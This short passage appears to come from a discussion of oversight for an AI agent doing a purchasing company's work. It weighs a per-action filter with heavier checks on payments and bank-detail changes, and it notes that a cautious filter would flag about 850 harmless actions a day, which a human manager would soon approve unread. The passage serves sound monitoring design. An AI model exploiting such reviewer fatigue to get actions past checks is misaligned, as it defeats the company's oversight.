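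The purchasing company could run a filter on every action and keep the more intensive checks for payments, changes to bank details and whatever the filter flags. Before setting the filter's sensitivity, it would have to decide who or what reviews the flagged actions. A filter as cautious as auto mode's first stage would flag about 850 harmless actions a day. A second model could clear those in a few seconds each, but a manager who received them all would soon start approving them without reading them.
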